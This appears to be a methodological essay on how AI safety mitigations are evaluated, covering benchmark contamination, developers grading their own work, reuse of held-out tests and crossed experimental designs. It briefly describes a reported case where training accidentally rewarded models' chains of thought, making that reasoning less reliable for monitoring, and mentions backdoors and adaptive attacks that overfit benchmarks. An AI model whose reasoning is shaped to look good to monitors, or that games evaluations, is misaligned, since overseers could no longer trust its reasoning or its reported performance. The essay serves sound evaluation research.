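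Sealing stops a team from tuning on the test, but it doesn't make the test any less like the training data. If a team writes 5,000 prompts from twenty templates and seals a random fifth of the prompts, all twenty templates will almost certainly appear in both the sealed and unsealed sets. *GuardNet* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks and prompt injection, cites a study by Fomin in which detectors' AUC (the chance of rating an attack as more suspicious than a harmless prompt) was up to 8.4 points higher with ordinary splits like this than when a whole dataset was left out. A team should therefore seal whole templates or whole sources of prompts.

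A stronger correction is to have outsiders who haven't seen the training data write the prompts, the grader and the scoring rule. The team first gives them a written definition of the failure, with some borderline cases but no test prompts. For sycophancy, the definition might be that a model endorses a false claim because its user believes it, when it would reject the same claim from a neutral source.

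Using an existing public benchmark takes less work, but its definition may differ from the team's. In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025), Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues found, as Desai and colleagues did, that widely used measures of bias rank the same models differently. If outsiders work from the team's own definition, a worse result is less likely to be due to such a mismatch.

### A second corpus by the same author

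Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, tries to correct the problem without involving outsiders. AgentTrust is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file, and decides whether to allow, warn, block or review it. Yang wrote 300 test scenarios and used them to develop the software. On the current scenarios, accuracy rose from 44% in a version with 22 rules to 94% in the next version, which had 68. Yang uses the term "self-refereeing" for the danger that a benchmark may encode a system's strengths when the same people develop both together.

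Yang took two main precautions. Four of the rules recognise made-up web addresses, such as evil.com, that appear in the scenarios. Yang left these four rules out of the version meant for real use and reported that version's 95% accuracy as the main result, instead of the 97% reached with them included. After freezing the rules, Yang also wrote a second corpus of 630 scenarios, covering tools and programming languages missing from the first.

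The rules didn't stay frozen, because when a new scenario exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The accuracy on the second corpus (96.7% in one table, 95.4% in others) was therefore measured after Yang had used that corpus to repair the software. Yang discloses this and doesn't present the result as a test on unseen scenarios. The score from before the repairs would have been a better guide to performance on new scenarios, and reporting it would have taken almost no extra work.

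A second corpus by the same author can reveal things that the first one missed, although it is not an independent measure. Switching off AgentTrust's component for decoding disguised commands made no difference on the first set of scenarios, but on the second it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.4% to 15.7%. However, Yang built the decoder before writing the disguised commands, so this result mainly shows that it handles the disguises its own designer thought of.

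Yang's influence is easiest to see in the labels. Yang also tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, by asking it for one of the same four verdicts. On the second corpus, AgentTrust matched Yang's labels 95.4% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 85.1%. But the published error rates imply that AgentTrust let through about 22 of the 344 dangerous actions, with or without a warning, while DeepSeek-V3 let through about 6. The two were almost equally good at leaving safe actions alone. AgentTrust's lead comes from cases involving the middle verdicts, "warn" and "review", where the right answer depends most on Yang's rubric. An outsider with different views on what deserves a warning might have found a much smaller lead, or none.

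*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that its developers keep updating against new threats. They tested it mainly on real traffic held out of training, and added sets of reproduced attacks in case the gains depended on something peculiar to that traffic. They also ran six public benchmarks, but used those to check that the updates hadn't damaged the guard's general ability. The evidence that the updates worked against new threats therefore came from tests the developers had assembled.

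### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out benchmark loses some of its value each time a team acts on a score from it, even if nobody sees the questions, because some of the changes that raised the score will have done so only by chance.

How quickly this happens depends on how much feedback the team gets. Under one protective rule, the Ladder, the team sees a new score only when that score clearly beats the previous best. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, explain that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy under this rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles the number of questions needed.

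But developers often score versions on several criteria at once, such as each type of harm and over-refusal. Many more versions can then set a record on at least one criterion, and each new record reveals a little more about the hidden questions. Allouah and Duchi prove that, with enough criteria, the required number of questions grows in the worst case with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 requires ten times as many questions. The number of criteria needed for this is only proportional to the logarithm of the number of submissions.

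They also attacked four real benchmarks of language models. They made thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to send each question to one of two existing models. They then combined the routers that had done well into a final one by majority vote. The final router never came first on held-out questions. When the attacker saw the separate task scores of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task, the final router came first on the reused questions in 95% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it did so in 49% of trials.

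These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem, and they cite reassuring evidence. When researchers collected fresh data for older image benchmarks, accuracy changed but models' relative progress mostly held up. An analysis of over a hundred public machine-learning competitions found little severe overfitting. But that evidence mostly concerns single scores and new questions of the same kind. In the jailbreak experiment by Chen and colleagues, gains on one benchmark hardly carried over to different benchmarks.

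Fresh questions don't solve the problem if a company can choose which result to publish. On LM Arena, the public votes between answers from two unnamed models. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* reports researchers' claims that the platform gave major companies undisclosed access to private testing. A company with that access could try several versions and release the one voters liked best.

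A team can also unknowingly train on something it meant to hold out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this happening with the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the reasoning becomes a less reliable sign of what the model intends. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function, which scores behaviour during training, in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

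Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of the reward function's input would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that 100 random samples include no affected ones is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood Research guesses that noticing the larger error would have taken a few hours of work, and that a process to prevent such errors would have taken a couple of weeks.

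A sealed benchmark needs similar checks. Its keeper can log every time anyone scores a model on it, search the training data for its prompts and close paraphrases, and replace it after an agreed number of uses.

### Better comparisons on the same benchmark

Some designs keep the benchmark but change the baseline for the treated model. Re-running the untreated model on the final prompts takes the fewest resources. Some prompts may have been selected because the untreated model failed on them by chance, and the re-run keeps the team from crediting the intervention when those failures don't recur.

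A format control is a second model that gets the same amount of training in the same templates, but on harmless subjects. If the untreated model fails on 30% of prompts, the format control on 20% and the treated model on 12%, then 10 points of the 18-point improvement come from the format or from retraining in general, and the other 8 come from the safety content. OpenAI's comparison of documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs worked in much the same way.

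Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used a similar control for prompts instead of training. A scaffold is software that passes a task through several calls to a model. In one experiment, Gringras gave six models 300 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The models answered either directly or through a chain of four calls, and Gringras varied how strongly the chain's instructions emphasized watching for misconceptions.

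| Model | Direct answer | Chain with minimal instructions | Chain with strong instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 69.0% | 79.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7% | 86.3% | 93.7% |

Strong instructions seem to help Llama 4 by 18.7 points compared with direct answers, but 10.3 of those points also appeared with minimal instructions, so only 8.4 came from the stronger wording. For GPT-5.2, the effect looks larger when strong instructions are compared with minimal ones (7.4 points) than with direct answers (3.0 points). With 300 questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

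The same study shows how hard it is to find an unrelated judge. Gemini 3 Flash graded the one benchmark that wasn't multiple choice, and Claude Opus 4.6 re-graded a sample. They agreed on 94.7% of 3,451 gradings. But Opus 4.6 was also one of the models Gringras was testing. Based on the published counts, the judges disagreed on about 8.4% of Opus 4.6's answers and 4.6% of the other models' answers. Opus 4.6 may have favored its own answers, but the counts don't show which way the disagreements went.

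A third judge, GPT-5.2, graded a sample of about 50 answers from that benchmark. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49, compared with 0.86 between Gemini and Opus 4.6. The sample was small and skewed towards long answers, but a team that had stopped after the second judge would still have been overconfident.

### Preregistration and a builder's conflict of interest

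Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses, measures and analysis plan before they collect data. A team that does this can't quietly drop a benchmark on which its mitigation failed. Gringras preregistered a study that eventually covered six models, four public benchmarks and 60,112 scored responses.

The plan proved useful when Gringras departed from it. An earlier version of the paper identified refusals by searching for keywords, although the plan specified a judge model. The revised paper uses the judge model and compares the two methods on five exploratory findings. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. Readers could have criticised the keyword search without the plan, but the plan gave them a record of what Gringras had intended before seeing any results.

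Preregistration didn't guarantee a good measure. Gringras first registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, but they turned out to be factual questions about AI. He registered a replacement in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control. The paper also lists nine departures from the plan, four of which he later reversed. The others included a different statistical model, a sixth AI model and a mistaken limit on the length of answers.

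Gringras discloses a conflict of interest that more AI researchers will face. He built the evaluation software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which could have influenced the wording of prompts or the rules for extracting answers in its own favor. Gringras used the same code for every model, automated the scoring and repeated the main analysis without Opus 4.6. With all models included, a scaffold that splits a question into parts and recombines the answers lowered safety scores by 7.3 points. Without Opus 4.6, the drop was 5.6 points and still clear, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds were no longer statistically significant.

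Leaving out Opus 4.6's scores doesn't remove its influence on the software that tested the other five models. Gringras rates the remaining risk as medium and asks for a replication with software built using a different model. The bias is harder to correct in a mitigation paper, because the designers can't leave their own mitigation out of the evaluation.

### Evaluation by another team

Outside evaluators can repeat a test to check whether the developer ran it properly, or design a new one to check whether the original suited the developer's model. Epoch AI, a research group, re-ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on leading models. For seven of the models, the developers' own figures ranged from 2.8 points higher than Epoch's to 2.7 points lower, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the developers ran the test properly,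 but it doesn't show whether they chose tests that suited their models, because both sides used the same questions.

Repeating a test can also repeat its flaws. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines how many of a system's refusals are due to its guardrail. With the same attack, prompts, guardrail and judge, the guardrail had a significant benefit in either three of four cases or none, depending only on which text filled a slot inside the system. In effect, the set-up determined what the guardrail could read during scoring. Outside evaluators usually bring a stronger attack, but that would not have revealed this problem. Evaluators therefore need to inspect the whole set-up as well as the scores.

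A team that can't find outside evaluators can at least publish its results for every prompt, so that others can apply the robust-estimator test or compare templates.

### Measuring the bias itself

None of these designs shows how large the bias usually is. To measure it, several teams could score every mitigation on every team's benchmark. This extends the cross-design experiment in biostatistics, in which pairs of methods swapped study designs. The analysis then fits:

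improvement = mitigation effect + benchmark effect + own-benchmark advantage + noise

The mitigation effect is how well a mitigation does in general, and the benchmark effect is how easy it is to improve scores on a benchmark. The own-benchmark advantage applies only when the same team made the mitigation and the benchmark.

Suppose three teams have each made a mitigation (A, B and C) and a benchmark (a, b and c). The table shows how much each mitigation reduces failures on each benchmark, in percentage points, with each team's result on its own benchmark in bold.

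| Mitigation | Benchmark a | Benchmark b | Benchmark c |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **30** | 25 | 15 |
| B | 15 | **30** | 10 |
| C | 10 | 15 | **15** |

The average gain on a team's own benchmark is (30 + 30 + 15) / 3 = 25 points. The average of the other six results is 90 / 6 = 15 points, so the own-benchmark advantage is 10 points. Subtracting one average from the other is enough here because every mitigation and every benchmark appears once among the bold results and twice among the rest. Strong mitigations and easy benchmarks therefore affect both averages equally.

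The full model fits this invented table exactly. Mitigations A, B and C have effects of 20, 15 and 10 points. Benchmark b adds 5 points to every mitigation's gain, benchmark c subtracts 5, and benchmark a has no effect. For example, the model predicts a gain of 10 − 5 + 10 = 15 points for mitigation C on benchmark c, which matches the table.

A team that looked only at its own row would misjudge its advantage. Team B gains 30 points on its own benchmark and an average of 12.5 on the others, an apparent advantage of 17.5. The same calculation gives team C an apparent advantage of 2.5. The actual advantage is 10 for both teams. The estimates differ because benchmark b is easy to improve on and benchmark c is hard, which a team can learn only by seeing how other mitigations do on them.

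#### How many teams it would take

Real results would contain noise. If the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of σ and there are n teams, the standard error of the advantage is σ / √(n − 1). With a σ of 10 points and three teams, the standard error is 7.1 points, so an advantage of 10 points could easily be chance. With ten teams, it is 3.3 points, and the same advantage would be three standard errors from zero.

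A simpler check is to shuffle which mitigation is paired with which benchmark and see how often the advantage is as large as in the true pairing. Three teams allow only six pairings, so even if the true one gives the largest advantage, as it does in the table, that would happen by chance one time in six. Four teams allow 24 pairings, and four is the smallest number of teams that could give a result below the usual 5% threshold.

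The computing would be affordable. If all ten teams apply their mitigations to the same base model and each benchmark has 500 prompts, the table would require 50,000 answers from treated models and 5,000 from the untreated one. Gringras scored more than that. It would probably be harder to persuade ten teams to share unreleased benchmarks and to finish their mitigations before seeing the other teams' benchmarks. Each team should also set up its own mitigation, so that outsiders' inexperience with it isn't mistaken for bias.

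The estimated bias can also depend on whether researchers measure improvement in percentage points or as the share of failures removed. Suppose mitigation A removes 60% of failures on any benchmark and mitigation B removes 40%. A's designers wrote benchmark a, where the untreated model fails on 50% of prompts, and B's designers wrote benchmark b, where it fails on 25%. A lowers the failure rate by 30 points on a and 15 on b, while B lowers it by 20 and 10. The average reduction is 20 points on the designers' own benchmarks and 17.5 on the others, an apparent advantage of 2.5 points, although each mitigation removes the same share of failures on both benchmarks. The advantage disappears if the analysis uses the share of failures removed. Researchers should fit the statistical model with both measures.

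### Separating partiality from specialisation

The 10 points in the worked table can reflect differences in the teams' goals as well as partiality. Team A may have set out to stop models from endorsing false claims, and team B to stop them from overpraising users' work. Each team would then write a benchmark for its own problem and do best on it, even if both were fair.

Specialisation of this kind is common among guard models. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 of them in eight domains, such as social media, and found that different models were strong in different domains but that their performance within a domain was fairly consistent. A guard that does well on its designers' social-media benchmark may therefore be good at moderating social media in general.

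To separate specialisation from partiality, each team would give its definition of the failure to outsiders, who would write a new benchmark from it. Every mitigation would then be scored on the new benchmarks too. A mitigation that is only specialised should keep its advantage on the outsiders' version of its own benchmark, but the advantage should shrink if its designers fitted the original benchmark to it.

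A third set of benchmarks would show why the advantage shrinks. After finishing its mitigation, each team would write another benchmark to its own definition, which nobody could use for development. Suppose the advantage is 10 points on the original benchmarks, 7 on the teams' new ones and 6 on the outsiders'. This suggests that 3 points came from using the original benchmarks in development, and 1 point from who wrote the prompts and the scoring rule, including any templates that a team reused out of habit. The other 6 points would be specialisation.

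As with the fractions test, those 6 points would mislead readers only if a paper claimed that its mitigation makes models safer in general. A team could also choose a narrow definition of the failure it targets because its mitigation handles that version well, and outsiders working from the same definition wouldn't correct for that choice.

### Crossed tables that already exist

Crossed layouts are already in use. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trains versions of a guard model on three public datasets, tests them on all three and marks the results where training and test data match. Because one team trained every version, the table shows the effect of overlap between training and test data rather than the effect of who wrote the benchmark.

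Researchers have also made crossed tables for benchmarks written by language models. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in languages such as Bemba, then translate all the texts into English and grade the translations. Each model ranked first on its own benchmark. They measured bias as the difference between a model's average rank on its own benchmark and on the other two. Claude ranked 0.55 places higher on its own, GPT 0.29 and Gemini 0.26.

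They then replaced the models' grades with those of an unrelated translation metric. The bias fell to 0.09 places for Claude, 0.24 for GPT and 0.12 for Gemini. This change removed most of the bias for one model but only about a fifth for another. Much of the remaining bias seems to come from the texts, because each model repeated its own phrases and patterns even on different topics.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a larger table with seven models. To adjust for difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score on the same benchmark, then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a benchmark written by people. Models' ratios were higher on their own benchmarks by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On this scale, 0.10 is the difference between an average score and one 10% above average.

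Yuan and colleagues also swapped the parts of a benchmark separately. Wrong answers in a model's own answer key accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, because a model tends to make the same mistakes when writing the key and taking the test. The choice and style of the questions mattered much less. In a safety benchmark, the nearest equivalent of the answer key is the rule for what counts as unsafe. AgentTrust's lead over DeepSeek-V3 depended on such a rule, so an outsider who writes new prompts but keeps the designers' grader may correct only a small part of the bias.

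*AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses language models to write tests of whether generated code is secure, found no systematic advantage for models on tests they had written. It used two groups of models to write separate sets of tests, then scored both groups on both sets, along with models that had written neither. Perhaps graders have less room to favour a model when testing code than when judging translations.

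These studies show that the method works, but they can't be used to estimate the size of the bias for safety mitigations, because the models under test wrote the benchmarks and no team was adjusting a mitigation to raise its score.

### What a survey of papers could add

A survey would be easier to organise, since it needs nobody's cooperation. *SoK* (2025) reviewed how 183 papers evaluate defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It found that many rely on outdated attacks and easy datasets. A survey of mitigation papers on that scale would have to record, for every measure in every paper:

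- who wrote the prompts, the grader and the scoring rule, and whether any of them had a stake in the mitigation
- whether the measure existed before the mitigation did
- how closely its prompts resemble the training data in content and format
- whether the team saw scores on it during development, and for how many versions
- the failure rates before and after the mitigation, the number of prompts and the base model
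- whether the team re-ran the baseline, and which judge it used

Two people should code each paper independently, and whoever rates the overlap shouldn't know the results. The most useful comparison would be between measures in the same paper, as in Wolf and Harbatkin's analysis of education studies.

Even a careful survey would be weaker than the crossed experiment. Papers seldom state how many versions a team tried, and they leave out benchmarks the team dropped. A team also chooses which outside benchmarks to report, so those results may also be inflated, which would hide part of the gap. Most importantly, few teams test rival mitigations on their new benchmark as carefully as they test their own. Without those results, a survey can't show whether a benchmark is biased or just easy for every mitigation.

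A small count from another field has the same weakness. In *The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium*, a post on a software company's blog, Omer (2026) looked at public benchmarks for software that extracts text from documents. Ten of them included a model from the benchmark's creator or sponsor. All ten models finished in the top three, and seven came first. The creators may have favoured their own models, but companies with good models may also be more likely to publish benchmarks, and a company whose model did badly could have left it out. Scoring all the models on benchmarks that outsiders wrote to the same specifications would help distinguish these explanations.
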